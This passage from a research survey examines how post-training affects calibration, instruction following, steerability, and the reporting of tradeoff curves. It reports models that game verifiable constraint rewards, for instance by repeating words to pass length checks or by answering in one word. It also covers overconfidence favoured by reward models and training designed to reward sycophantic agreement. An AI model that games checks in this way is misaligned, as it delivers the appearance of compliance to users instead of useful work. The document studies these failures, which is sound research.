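Asking the question again often doesn't expose these errors. Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question that a post-trained model had confidently answered wrong, and in 68% of cases the model kept repeating the same wrong answer. They also tested whether semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, could separate right answers from wrong ones. It scored 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for post-trained ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

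*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) also measured confidence by repeated sampling, in models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but post-trained models were not. Base models lost their calibration when they reasoned in writing before answering, so the reasoning may cause part of the overconfidence in assistants that reason first.

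Nakkiran and colleagues explain both results through the pretraining loss. Suppose a base model gives 70% of its probability to one answer on a certain kind of question, but such answers are right only 60% of the time. Lowering that probability would reduce the loss, and pretraining should make such an easy improvement. But the model can only correct the probability if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. That is harder when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning. Reinforcement learning and DPO use different losses, so this argument is no reason to expect calibration to survive them.

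High agreement between samples can also depend on how the user words the question. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrased questions. The base model was well calibrated on individual paraphrases, while the chat model's answers depended more on the wording.

### Isolating preference tuning

Huang and colleagues followed one line of models based on Llama-3.1-8B through supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning with DPO, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Supervised fine-tuning concentrated the probabilities on fewer options at the start of an answer. Preference tuning added to this change by widening the gap between the score of the model's chosen token and those of the alternatives, including when the chosen token was wrong.

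Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always cause overconfidence. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data in different ways and found that supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. For DPO, the preferred response was the correct label, and the rejected response was a random wrong label or, for mathematics and trivia questions, an empty reply. The preferences therefore contained no human bias towards confident answers, which suggests that the training method can damage calibration by itself. The starting model had already been post-trained, so the experiment doesn't show how DPO would affect a base model.

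Xiao and colleagues attribute poor calibration after preference tuning to what they call preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one reply to another, a model that reflected their views would favour it by 70 to 30, but preference-tuned models tend to favour it more strongly. Xiao and colleagues argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is right.

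Xiao and colleagues tested four models that they describe as preference-tuned, on questions about medicine, science and general knowledge. Using the probabilities of the answer letters, they found ECE values from 0.14 to 0.20. But they chose these models for their poor calibration, so the results don't show how common the problem is. The model with the lowest ECE, Vicuna-7B, may not be preference-tuned. They list it as tuned with human feedback, but their description of its training mentions only fine-tuning on conversations that users shared. They also found that further fine-tuning on questions with known answers could restore much of the models' calibration without lowering accuracy.

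Reinforcement learning can cause overconfidence even without human preferences. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that training on mathematics problems with checkable answers raised models' confidence and made their overconfidence worse. Their expected calibration error was already above 0.3 before this training.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to accept wrong answers planted in its prompts. The model received a reward of 1 for agreeing and −1 for contradicting, plus up to 0.5 for confident language. Despite the paper's title, this training barely changed calibration. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.103, which was far from statistically significant (p = 0.38).

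The training may have been too weak, since it lasted only 750 steps and included a fairly strong KL penalty. It also rewarded confident wording, while the test measured the probabilities of the answer letters. A model could learn to write "definitely" more often without changing those probabilities much. Because the reward was artificial, the result is weak evidence about training on real human preferences.

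### Confidence in words

Stated confidence gives more direct evidence about preferences, because a reward model can score it. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) added a confidence score to each response from a standard test of reward models. Some comparisons used two copies of the same response, one with a score from 0 to 3 and the other with a score from 7 to 10. The reward models consistently preferred the more confident copy, even when the original test had marked that response as the worse of a pair.

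Leng and colleagues then asked language models to rate their confidence after each answer. On a test of common sense, models tuned with PPO or DPO gave mostly high ratings, while the supervised models they came from gave a wider range. To see how training caused this, they tuned a supervised Llama 3 model once with ordinary PPO and once with a version in which some training prompts asked for a confidence score. The table shows the ECE of the stated confidence when the models reasoned before answering.

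| Test | Supervised model | Ordinary PPO | PPO with confidence prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Science (SciQ) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Counting objects | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

Leng and colleagues say that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but for Llama 3 it lowered ECE in nine of twelve tests, counting those in which the model answered directly. One reason is that accuracy improved. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, while average stated confidence rose from about 98% to almost 100%. This narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but the model's confidence was no better as a guide to which answers were wrong.

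When some training prompts asked for a confidence score, ECE was higher than the supervised model's in nine of the twelve tests. On those prompts, the reward model scored the stated confidence along with the answer, so its bias could affect the confidence the model learned to state. Replacing the reward model with one trained to prefer low confidence on bad answers reduced ECE with direct answers from 0.22 to 0.12 on CommonsenseQA and from 0.10 to 0.03 on SciQ, which supports this explanation.

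Calibration may also depend on who wrote the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models are overconfident when they assess their own answers.

Most users never ask a model for a confidence score and instead judge its confidence from its wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared how often models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families expressed certainty and doubt. When prompted to say how sure they were, the base and supervised models expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the models tuned with human feedback expressed certainty more often.

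Zhou and colleagues looked for the cause in an open reward model and the human comparisons used to train it. The reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. It therefore penalised doubt rather than rewarding emphatic certainty. The human comparisons showed a much weaker bias against expressions of doubt, which appeared in 5.0% of the rejected texts and 4.5% of the preferred ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts.

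This doesn't prove that annotators objected to the doubt itself. People tend to hedge when they don't know the answer, so the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways. The reward model's scores are also hard to interpret, because Zhou and colleagues tested it on fragments such as "I think it's", with no answer attached.

A model can seem confident without claiming certainty. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities and the opening words of an AI system's reply, then asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that expressed certainty. When the reply expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

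## Does training a language model to follow instructions strictly make its answers worse?

Training a model to follow instructions strictly often makes its answers worse when the reward covers only instructions that a program can check. Models trained this way satisfy many more constraints on length, wording and format, but judges rate their answers lower, and some answers shrink to almost nothing. Adding a reward for content has prevented most of this damage, but the models then improved much less at following constraints.

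### Rewarding what a program can check

Each training prompt combines an ordinary request, such as one for a tiramisu recipe, with one or more constraints like those in IFEval. Training uses GRPO, and in the simplest version the reward is the share of constraints the answer satisfies. Nothing in this process checks whether the recipe would work, just as GenEval does not check whether a picture is ugly.

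In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) further trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model already tuned with DPO. They suspected that developers had fitted their models to IFEval's 25 types of constraint, so they built IFBench, a test with 300 prompts and 58 new constraint types. Their training data used IFEval's types and 29 others, none of which appear in IFBench. The table also includes AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers to general requests.

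| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before constraint training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraint reward only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraint and preference rewards | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The model got much better at following constraints it had never trained on, so it had learned more than tricks specific to IFEval. It lost only about one point on school mathematics and two on the knowledge test MMLU. But its AlpacaEval score fell by more than a third. When GPT-4.1 rated how well each answer dealt with the request, ignoring the constraints, it rated the answers from before the training higher.

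For the last row, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model trained on human preferences. An answer that earned some constraint reward gained an extra point if the reward model scored it above a threshold, and lost half a point otherwise. This recovered most of the AlpacaEval score but kept less than a quarter of the gain on IFBench. Some of that difference may come from shorter training, since this run lasted 1,100 steps and the standard set-up about 2,000. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) argues that mixing rewards like this trades one ability for another. Its method checks whether an answer meets the intent of the request and uses trip wires to detect cheating.

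### An answer that passes every check

One of Pyatkin and colleagues' prompts is a word problem about a flower shop. The shop sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and every 1-yuan price cut sells 25 more pots. The model must find the price cut that gives the highest profit. The prompt also has four constraints:

- use the word "interview" at least five times
- write at least 972 words
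- include the words "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder"
- highlight at least six sections

The correct answer is a cut of 19.6 yuan, for a daily profit of 10,404 yuan. The over-trained model instead repeated "call implement physical shoulder interview interview" in bold. The text never mentions flowers, but after 162 repetitions it is 972 words long and passes all four checks.

Other constraints favour very short answers. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks what a piece of code does and forbids using any word more than five times. Before constraint training, the model gave a decent explanation that satisfied the constraint, but afterwards its whole answer was "config".

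The problem also appears in leading commercial and open models. Yoon and colleagues had three judge models rate answers to IFBench prompts from 1 to 10, and found that models satisfying more constraints tended to give worse answers. All the models did well when the constraints were removed. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, scored 9.33 on one request, but when the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and scored 2.00. This comparison can't isolate the cause, because developers train these models differently. But they also examined three pairs of Olmo 3 models, each consisting of a DPO model and a version trained further with reinforcement learning on constraints and other tasks. In all three pairs, the version with reinforcement learning followed more constraints and gave worse answers.

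### How much of the loss is avoidable?

Some loss of quality is unavoidable if the constraint is awkward. For example, nobody can write a good recipe without repeating a word, so a model that starts obeying that constraint will write lower-rated recipes even if its training was perfect.

Yoon and colleagues' own training experiments show that this explains only part of the loss. They trained three models, two of them both with and without written reasoning, for five settings in total. On average, constraint training raised the share of IFBench prompts satisfied from 27% to 45% and lowered quality from 4.5 to 3.0. Quality fell by 2.05 points where the model failed the check before training and passed afterward. But it also fell by 1.26 points where the model passed both times, so training made those answers worse without improving adherence.

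Yoon and colleagues propose a correction called CALIF. Before training, the model writes one answer to the full prompt and another to the request without its constraints. A frozen copy of the model then calculates how probable each answer is, per token, as a reply to the request without constraints. These two probabilities set a range. During training, an answer within the range earns a small bonus on top of its constraint reward, and one below it earns only the constraint reward. An answer above the range earns nothing, because very predictable text is often repetitive. The table shows how this and other rewards affected Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the models.

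| Reward | IFBench prompts satisfied (%) | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before constraint training | 22.2 | 3.98 |
| Constraints only | 41.4 | 2.16 |
| Constraints only, strongest KL penalty | 23.0 | 3.98 |
| Constraints plus a bonus for probability, with no upper limit | 36.8 | 1.91 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 |

A strong KL penalty protected quality only by preventing almost all of the improvement in instruction adherence. CALIF kept about a third of that improvement without reducing quality. The unlimited bonus more than tripled answer length, largely through repetition.

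*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) rewards content more directly. Its prompts ask for a document on a given topic, and a judge model checks whether each section covers the required points. Qwen2.5-7B trained on these prompts improved slightly on two outside tests of complex instructions, AdvancedIF and ComplexBench. When it was trained on Pyatkin and colleagues' constraints instead, it got slightly worse on both, and the median length of its answers fell from 114 words to 28.5. However, the model trained on constraints improved from 27.0% to 43.0% on IFBench, while the one trained on documents scored 27.8%.

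So developers can avoid the damage to quality, but nobody in these studies did so and kept the full gain in constraint following. Part of that gain may not be worth keeping, because a one-word answer passes many checks that are hard to pass with a useful answer.

### Do format demands lower accuracy?

A related question is whether following an instruction makes a model worse at the task itself. Most of the evidence concerns formats such as JSON, which other software can read. These experiments compare the same model's answers with and without the format requirement, so they measure the effect of meeting that requirement while answering, not the effect of training a model to follow instructions.

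*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) found that strict formats could hurt reasoning but help with classification, where they limit the possible answers. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues questioned such findings in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (2025). Their simple comparisons of GPT-4o's scores suggested that formats helped on some tasks and hurt on others, but their causal analysis found no effect in 43 of 48 scenarios.

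*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), the largest of these studies, suggests that requiring a specific format makes many open models less accurate. It tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic in four formats. Accuracy was significantly lower than with free-form answers in 72 of 144 comparisons and significantly higher in four. Most of the loss appeared when the prompt asked for the format, without software that blocks tokens that would break it. Three of the four commercial models tested lost little or no accuracy from the prompt alone.

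Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that how much accuracy a model loses when it follows a format depends on its spare capacity. The test used 100 very hard mathematics problems and a long JSON template. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without the template, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% and GPT-4o-mini from 62.3% to 34.3%. Accuracy fell much less when the prompt asked for the same content in prose, so the extra content can't explain the whole loss.

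But when Lee and colleagues tested Haiku 4.5 on competition mathematics in JSON, its accuracy rose slightly. Fan's problems were harder, and much of Haiku's loss came from answers that were cut off when they ran out of space. The template also required a lot of writing, including a restatement of the problem and a check of each step. Requiring only valid JSON lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 9 points, which was not statistically significant, compared with 26 points for the template. The idea of spare capacity is also hard to test because Haiku and Sonnet were almost equally accurate without JSON.

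In both studies, letting the model solve the problem freely and then convert its answer to the required format recovered most of the lost accuracy. With this method, Haiku reached 82% on Fan's problems. Much of the loss therefore comes from solving the problem and formatting the answer at the same time.

Constraints can make a model less accurate even when it would have met them anyway. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model had solved and added five constraints that described its correct answer, such as its length or method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 91% of these problems on average, and many mid-sized open models solved 65% to 82%.

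These figures overstate the interference. The test includes only problems that the model got right the first time, so any change to the prompt can only lower the score. On mathematics, merely rewording the problem at greater length lowered six models' scores by 2 to 7 points. The constraints lowered them by 3 to 8 points more than the rewording did, and that difference is a better estimate of the constraints' effect.

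### Adapting to examples and perspectives

Users can show a model what to do with examples instead of explicit rules, such as by pasting in five old emails and asking for a sixth in the same style. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) call the ability to adapt in this way *in-context steerability* in *Spectrum Tuning*. It requires the model to use new information in the prompt to override its usual tendencies, rather than retrieve knowledge from training.

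They assembled more than 90 tasks that require this, many of which involve predicting one person's answers. In a typical task, the prompt contains a task description and some of a person's survey answers, and the model predicts the next answer. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, using whichever of three prompt formats worked best for each tuned model. Accuracy was significantly lower after tuning in 35 of 76 comparisons and higher in seven. On ordinary tests of ability, also with examples in the prompt, accuracy was higher after tuning in 8 of 24 comparisons and lower in two. The tuned models could still learn from examples that only elicited a skill they already had.

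Hu and colleagues found that post-training greatly improved Gemma-3-12B's IFEval score. But its accuracy at predicting a person's answers to the World Values Survey, with up to 21 of their earlier answers in the prompt, fell slightly, from 42.1% to 40.4%. The probability it typically gave to the person's real answer fell much further, from about 22% to under 2%, because the tuned model was far too confident in its guesses.

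Sorensen and colleagues then fine-tuned the base models on long series of examples from many such tasks, a method they call Spectrum Tuning, so that each model had to keep revising its predictions as it read. On tasks from new sources, accuracy matched the base model's in ten of fifteen comparisons, beat it in three and fell short in two. Gemma's accuracy on the World Values Survey was 42.6%. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to destroy steerability. However, these models weren't trained on chat-style data, so the results don't show that a good chat assistant could stay as steerable.

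Post-training can even make a model worse at following a direct instruction. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one that favours the individual and one that favours the group. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to prefer one side, with separate runs for each side of six cultural values. They then described one side's principle in the prompt and told the model to answer according to it.

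At first, the models could take either side on request. As supervised fine-tuning went on, they increasingly gave the trained answer whichever side the prompt asked for, even on topics left out of training. DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and reinforcement learning on Llama-3.1 had similar effects, and a weaker KL penalty made the effects worse. When the models answered in their own words, they lost the ability to take either side later in training.

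Most of the failures don't look like refusals. Dierking and colleagues also asked the models which answer expressed the described principle, and this ability declined along with steerability. Briefly training Llama-3.1 on that recognition task raised both from near zero to over 90%, while the model mostly kept its trained preference. The two kinds of prompt had similar wording, which may explain part of the recovery. The original training was deliberately one-sided, so deployed assistants have probably lost much less.

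### One score for several abilities

A single instruction-following score can hide all of these changes. Artificial Analysis, a widely used site that compares AI models, bases its instruction-following rating only on how many IFBench constraints a model satisfies, so the answer "config" would get full marks.

A broader test can have the same problem if readers see only its average. When Yoon and colleagues trained Tülu 3 on constraints alone, its ComplexBench score for format rose from 51.4 to 55.4, while usefulness and factual accuracy fell from 58.9 to 50.0. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) finds that overall accuracy can hide losses on particular types of constraint when a model reasons before answering, and recommends checking each type separately. Even a full breakdown by constraint type would miss a loss of steerability. Detecting that loss requires prompts that ask the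 model to adapt to a person or a point of view it doesn't favour by default.

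## How should a tradeoff curve be drawn and reported?

Separate scores show what a model gained and lost in training, but not whether another model or setting would have lost less for the same gain. To find out, researchers plot one measure against another, with a point for each model at each setting. Small plotting choices can change which model looks best.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

*ParetoSlider* (Golan, Finkelson and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definitions, in which one model dominates another if it does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of models that no other model dominates. Suppose model A scores 8 for quality and 0.2 for diversity, B scores 6 and 0.5, and C scores 5 and 0.4. B dominates C, so nobody has a reason to choose C. A and B are both on the front, and the choice between them depends on how much the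 user values diversity.

A front drawn from test results contains the best of the models tested, and a better model may exist. Some papers also offer a mathematical guarantee, but it can be weaker than it sounds. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) proves that its method of training on several rewards converges to a "Pareto stationary" point, where some weighted average of the rewards' gradients is zero. A reward's gradient is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises the reward fastest. The average may put all its weight on one reward, so a model stuck at a poor local maximum of the length reward is Pareto stationary even if its writing could easily become more cheerful without lowering that reward. This contradicts the paper's description of such a point as one where no reward can rise without another falling.

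### Sweeping a knob

One model can appear at many points on the plot because developers and users can adjust its settings. A knob is any setting that moves a model along a tradeoff curve, and sweeping a knob means measuring the model at a series of values of that setting.

| Knob | What it controls | Cost of each new point |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance scale | How strongly each denoising step exaggerates the effect of the prompt | New images |
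| Sampling temperature | How often a language model picks less probable tokens | New text |
| β | The penalty for leaving the reference model during training | A new training run |
| Adapter scale | How much of the tuning to apply, when a small add-on to the weights (an adapter) holds all the changes | New outputs |
| Weight interpolation | The proportions in which to average the weights of two models | New outputs |

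Weight interpolation between a reference model and its tuned version gives the weights $\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\mathrm{tuned}}$, with α running from 0 to 1. The scores need not change in proportion to α. A model with α = 0.5 could keep most of the gain in reward and most of the original variety, or it could do worse than both the reference and tuned models.

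Sweeping temperature goes back to a dispute about text generators in the late 2010s. Researchers had proposed several generative adversarial networks (GANs) for text, which train a generator against a second network that learns to distinguish the generator's output from real writing. Most of the papers reported only quality, and a model that repeated one good sentence forever would get a perfect score on their usual measure.

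*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) compared these GANs with an ordinary language model trained to predict the next token. In one test, a known network generated all the training text and could then calculate how improbable each model's sentences were, with lower improbability meaning better quality.

| Model | Improbability of its sentences |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
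| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL | 6.91 |
| Ordinary model, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Ordinary model, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Ordinary model, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

The ordinary model ranked last in quality at temperature 1 and first at 0.4, with no further training. Its quality was highest near temperature zero, where a model writes practically the same thing every time. Caccia and colleagues therefore generated text from each model at many temperatures and plotted quality against diversity. The ordinary models matched or beat the GANs along the whole curve, so the GANs' apparent gain in quality had come largely from reduced diversity.

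A sweep doesn't show which metric to trust. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) used the same procedure to evaluate a new GAN. The GAN did slightly better than an ordinary model on a measure of overall distance from real text, but two other measures suggested that the ordinary model's samples were more diverse.

The same check applies to preference tuning. A tuned model at temperature 1 may behave much like its base model at a lower temperature. If the base model's curve passes through the tuned model's point, users could have gotten the same quality and diversity without tuning.

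### Curves for image models

Astolfi and colleagues drew such curves for four text-to-image models: Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1, XL and XL-Turbo, a faster version of XL. They varied the guidance scale for every model except Turbo, which doesn't have one. They also varied a filtering step that generates several images and keeps those with the highest CLIPScore. At each setting they measured realism, diversity and adherence, using the question-answering metric DSG for adherence, and plotted each pair of measures.

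Adherence and realism mostly rose together, while diversity fell as either rose. XL reached the highest adherence, with a score of at least 95% on DSG's questions, but the two older models produced more varied images. Guidance had the largest effect. Raising the guidance scale from 1.01 to 3 brought the biggest gain in adherence. Above 7.5, realism usually stopped improving, and for several models it eventually fell. Filtering changed the results in the same direction, but by less.

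XL's place on the plot depended on the metric. It was far from the front when Astolfi and colleagues measured realism and diversity by precision and recall, but on the front when they used DreamSim to compare images generated from the same prompt. They suggest that precision and recall penalised XL's smooth images because the Inception features behind those metrics are sensitive to fine detail.

Measured diversity also depended on how the images were grouped. PerCo, another model Astolfi and colleagues tested, compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. It had the highest diversity across prompts and the lowest within them, because different source pictures give different reconstructions, but repeated reconstructions of one picture look almost the same.

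These curves compare generations of models that differ in design and training, so they don't isolate preference tuning. Astolfi and colleagues, for example, attribute Turbo's loss of variety to the adversarial training that made it fast. Isolating the effect of tuning would require curves for one model before and after tuning, with the same knobs and prompts.

Sampling a setting's values unevenly can distort conclusions about its effect. The configurations tested for *D5P4* (2026), a method for generating varied text with diffusion language models, clustered in some parts of the front, which biased the correlation between each setting and the scores. To correct this, *D5P4* divided the setting's range into bins of equal width on a logarithmic scale, averaged the scores in each bin and calculated the correlation from those averages.

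### An example with five versions of FLUX

Chen and colleagues' results for FLUX show how much a front can depend on the choice of axes. Besides the systems described earlier, the table includes two more tuning methods, SRPO and the team's own D²-Align. All four tuned versions used HPS-v2.1 as the training reward.

| System | HPS-v2.1 | GenEval | Style coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned FLUX | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.179 |
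| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.130 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.044 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.623 | 0.234 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.253 |

With HPS and style coverage as the axes, D²-Align dominates both untuned FLUX and SRPO. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO have lower style coverage than D²-Align but higher HPS scores, so these three methods form the Pareto front. A reader of this plot would conclude that the untuned model is obsolete.

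But the tuned models were trained on HPS. When GenEval replaces HPS, untuned FLUX dominates DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, which have lower adherence and less variety. D²-Align still dominates SRPO, so the front now consists of untuned FLUX and D²-Align.

Even this front is uncertain. FLUX stays on it only because its GenEval score is 0.027 higher than D²-Align's. With one image for each of GenEval's 553 prompts, a score near 0.65 would have a standard error of about 0.02, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. With four images per prompt, the gap would be borderline significant. The published tables give no confidence intervals.

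Each system also has only one setting in this comparison. Raising the guidance scale might give untuned FLUX a higher HPS score, and stopping Flow-GRPO's training earlier might preserve more styles. Plotting a curve over several settings for each of the five systems could therefore change their ranking.

### Measuring a front by its area

Hypervolume reduces a front to one number. With two measures, it is the area of the region that the front dominates, bounded by a reference point that represents a poor result on both. A larger area means the front includes better results or covers a wider range of tradeoffs.

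For the front on HPS and style coverage, take an HPS of 0.29 and a coverage of 0 as the reference point. The region consists of three rectangles side by side. D²-Align covers the range of HPS from 0.29 to 0.343 at a height of 0.253, DanceGRPO extends it to 0.361 at a height of 0.130, and Flow-GRPO extends it to 0.367 at a height of 0.044:

$$0.053\times0.253+0.018\times0.130+0.006\times0.044\approx0.016$$

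The reference point affects more than the total area. The table shows the area for the whole front, for D²-Align alone, and for the other two systems together.

| Reference point (HPS, coverage) | Whole front | D²-Align alone | DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.0894 | 0.0868 | 0.0472 |
| (0.29, 0) | 0.0160 | 0.0134 | 0.0095 |
| (0.33, 0) | 0.0059 | 0.0033 | 0.0043 |

D²-Align has the larger area when the reference HPS is 0 or 0.29, but the GRPO pair has the larger area when the reference is 0.33. A high reference point gives more weight to small differences at the top of the HPS scale. Researchers should therefore choose the reference point before they see the results, explain the choice and publish the individual scores so that readers can try other reference points.

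In *ParetoSlider*, for example, Golan and colleagues trained one image model to accept a setting that shifts the balance between two rewards, such as making the requested edit and preserving the original picture. To compare methods, they rescaled each measure so that the worst method scored 0 and the best scored 1, then used (0, 0) as the reference point. Adding one very poor method to the comparison can therefore change every other method's hypervolume. A model with the worst score on either measure also adds no hypervolume, even if it is on the front. Flow-GRPO would add none in the FLUX example because it has the lowest style coverage.

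On image editing, *ParetoSlider* had a hypervolume of 0.574, compared with 0.561 for sweeping the text guidance scale of an existing model. ParetoSlider was measured at five settings and the guidance sweep at four, and an extra setting can raise a hypervolume but cannot lower it. The test used 100 prompts, and the results have no uncertainty intervals. Golan and colleagues also report that high guidance oversaturated the images, which supports their method better than the 0.013 difference in hypervolume does.

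### Choosing a model at random for each request

A service could reach points between two models without new training by sending each request to model A with probability *p* and otherwise to model B. For scores that are averages over single outputs, the expected results lie on the straight line between the two models. Any model below that line is therefore a poor choice, even if neither A nor B dominates it.

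HPS and GenEval are both averages of this kind. Sending 89% of requests to Flow-GRPO and 11% to untuned FLUX would give an HPS of about 0.361 and a GenEval score of about 0.533. DanceGRPO has the same HPS and a GenEval score of 0.522, which puts it slightly below the line. The gap is too small to rule out chance. D²-Align is well above the line.

Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't follow this rule, because it pools answers before comparing confidence with accuracy. Suppose models A and B always report 70% confidence, but A is right 50% of the time and B is right 90% of the time. Each has an ECE of 0.20. An equal mixture of the two is right 70% of the time, so its ECE is 0, although no individual answer has become more trustworthy. The Brier score averages over single answers, so it stays on the line. It is 0.29 for A, 0.13 for B and 0.21 for the mixture.

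Diversity measures pool outputs as well. If the service picks a model afresh for every sample, the mean distance between two samples is

$$D_{\mathrm{mix}}=p^2D_A+(1-p)^2D_B+2p(1-p)D_{AB}$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the mean distances within each model's outputs and $D_{AB}$ is the mean distance between an output of A and an output of B. Imagine two image models that each repeat a single picture, with a distance of 0.6 between the two pictures. Each model has a diversity of 0, but an equal mixture has a diversity of 0.3. With cosine distance, a mixture never falls below the line, and it rises above it whenever the two models' average embeddings differ (with every embedding scaled to length 1).

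The result also depends on when the service chooses a model. If it chooses one model per prompt and draws all of that prompt's samples from it, average diversity within prompts stays on the line. A paper that draws a straight line on a diversity plot should therefore explain how the models were combined or report measurements of the mixture itself.

### Giving the baseline the same chances

Papers usually test a new method with carefully chosen settings but run the baseline at its defaults. *Guidance Matters* shows how much this can exaggerate the new method's advantage. On 3,200 prompts, images from a method called Z-Sampling scored higher on HPS v2 than those from ordinary guidance at a scale of 5.5 in 91% of cases. Part of Z-Sampling's effect was equivalent to using a scale of about 12.4, and its win rate fell to 72% against ordinary guidance at that scale. In the same kind of test, the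 win rate of the paper's decoy method fell from 67% to 47%.

Adherence scores also change with the guidance scale. Raising the scale from 5.5 to about 14 increased Stable Diffusion XL's GenEval score from 55.8% to 59.6%, but the score was only 56.5% at a scale of about 16. If a tuned model scores three points higher than a baseline at the baseline's default scale, a user might be able to get the same gain by adjusting the baseline's scale.

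Each method also needs the same number of settings, because the best of many noisy scores tends to rise with the number tried. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined min-p, a sampling method that discards tokens much less probable than the most probable one. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) had reported that min-p improved both quality and diversity. But in one of that paper's evaluations, min-p had about twice as many settings as top-p, a common alternative, and about ten times as many as plain temperature sampling.

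Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the samplers on school mathematics, at 31 temperatures and up to six values of each sampler's own parameter, and averaged the results over three random seeds. They repeatedly drew equal numbers of settings for each sampler and compared the best score in each draw. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. With a second prompt format, it scored higher than the others for 2 of 12 models.

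They also found a problem with comparing samplers at equal temperatures. In a later human study by min-p's developers, min-p beat its rivals at some high temperatures. But those settings were dominated, because min-p got better ratings for both quality and diversity at other settings. Its advantage at those high temperatures therefore doesn't matter to anyone choosing the best available output.

Comparing models at matched diversity avoids this problem. The researcher chooses a level of diversity, finds the setting at which each model reaches it, and compares their quality at those settings. If one model is better at low diversity and the other at high diversity, the curves cross and neither model is better overall. The report should then give the range of diversity in which each model is better.

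A separate comparison at identical sampling settings shows what training changed in the model's behaviour and by how much. Both models need the same temperature or guidance scale, prompt template, number of denoising steps and number of samples per prompt. A paper can report this comparison alongside the full sweep, which shows whether adjusting a sampling setting could have produced the same change.

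### Held-out metrics and random error

A curve whose axes are the training rewards shows mainly that training worked. He and Maghsudi trained GPT-2 to write film reviews that were both positive and long, then plotted the sentiment and length rewards during training. Their method ended higher than the baselines on both rewards. But they drew no Pareto front. One baseline added the two rewards with fixed weights, and varying those weights would have given it its own curve. A padded review can also earn the same length reward as a thorough one. They do show the spread of results over eight training runs for GPT-2.

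Golan and colleagues checked their results with metrics they hadn't used in their own training. For images that ranged from photorealistic to sketch-like, they trained on PickScore and a purpose-built sketch score, then tested with CLIPScore and ratings from a vision-language model. CLIPScore wasn't a fully independent test, because their starting model had already been trained on it and PickScore. The baseline with fixed reward weights started from the same model, which makes that comparison fairer. For editing, they tested with ratings from GPT-4o, which were not used in training.

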